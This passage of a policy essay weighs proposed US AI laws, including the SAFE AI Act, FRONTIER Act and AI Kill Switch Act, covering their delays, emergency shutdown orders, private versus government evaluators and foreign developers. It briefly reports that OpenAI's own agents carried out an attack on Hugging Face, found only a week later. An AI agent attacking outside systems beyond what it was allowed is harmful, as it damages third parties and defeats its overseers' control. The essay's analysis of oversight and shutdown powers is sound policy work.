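Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it on 1 February 2027, which would be extremely fast, they would not apply until August 2028. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. With that lag, open models could catch up with two successive generations of closed models before the government's evaluators had started work.

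Congress produced the FRONTIER Act quickly, but passing a bill is harder than introducing one. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises Congress for taking only seven weeks to get from the June draft to the July bill. In September, though, none of the eleven bills that grew out of Obernolte's draft had reached the House floor, and he called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

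Some powers don't need 18 months. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, because stopping one model takes much less preparation than writing standards for all of them. During the 18 months, the public would depend on company restraint for ordinary precautions and on the emergency power for the worst cases. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with duties that companies already carry out, such as publishing frameworks, since those need no new testing methods.

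A law can also go out of date after it takes effect, so the AI Kill Switch Act has officials update its definitions every year. This makes the law more flexible but less predictable, because a later administration could narrow the definitions until the law covered almost nobody.

### Whether officials would know enough

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could immediately use a kill switch law against a cyber intrusion. He also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to be safer.

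He is probably right about speed. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so the government could hardly have ordered it to shut them down in time. An order would be more useful against a continuing danger, such as a hosted model that criminals use every day and its developer refuses to withdraw.

His second worry applies to some rules more than others. A developer can satisfy a duty to publish a framework with a mediocre one. Treating the SAFE AI Act as a checklist would be harder, because the commerce secretary could still block a model whose paperwork was in order. That discretion raises the questions Frazier (2026) poses in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* about who may shut down an AI system, what exactly they would shut off and when it would be justified.

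One of the two ways the bills offer to get the expertise is a competitive market of private verifiers. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts follow this approach. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, supports it. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he argues that the technology moves too fast for legislators to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. But developers could choose lenient verifiers unless verifiers are held accountable for their mistakes or the regulator takes away their licences.

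The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators instead. If CAISI spent its entire budget of about $10 million a year on evaluators inside five companies, it would have $2 million for each company. If each expert cost $400,000, a figure made up for illustration, that would pay for five people per company, one fewer than METR has at Anthropic, and leave nothing for CAISI's other work. Congress would have to increase the budget several times over for the law to work as its sponsors intend.

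### Whether foreign developers would escape

A US law that slows American companies could let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei makes a version of this argument against a full pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Schiff sees the same race as a reason to regulate. He told a conference in October that the whole industry faces "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to be enough (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A US statute can solve that problem among American companies, but it would not end a race between countries.

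However, a law can apply to companies regardless of where they are based. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that supplies a model in the EU. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that operate a large model as well as those that built it, so an American cloud provider selling access to a Chinese model could receive a shutdown order if it met the revenue test. If the hypothetical developer were in Beijing and published its model's weights, American and European officials could punish companies that hosted the model, but neither law would do much about copies already downloaded.

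How far American companies would fall behind depends on what the law delays. A developer could keep training its next model during a 60-day licensing review, so it would lose two months of sales on each release without falling another two months behind each time. It would keep at least half of its lead over open models in hacking. Limits on how fast a company may improve its models, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, could cause delays that add up with each generation. The objection about foreign rivals is therefore much stronger against those limits, and against Sanders's ban, than against a requirement to test a model before selling it.
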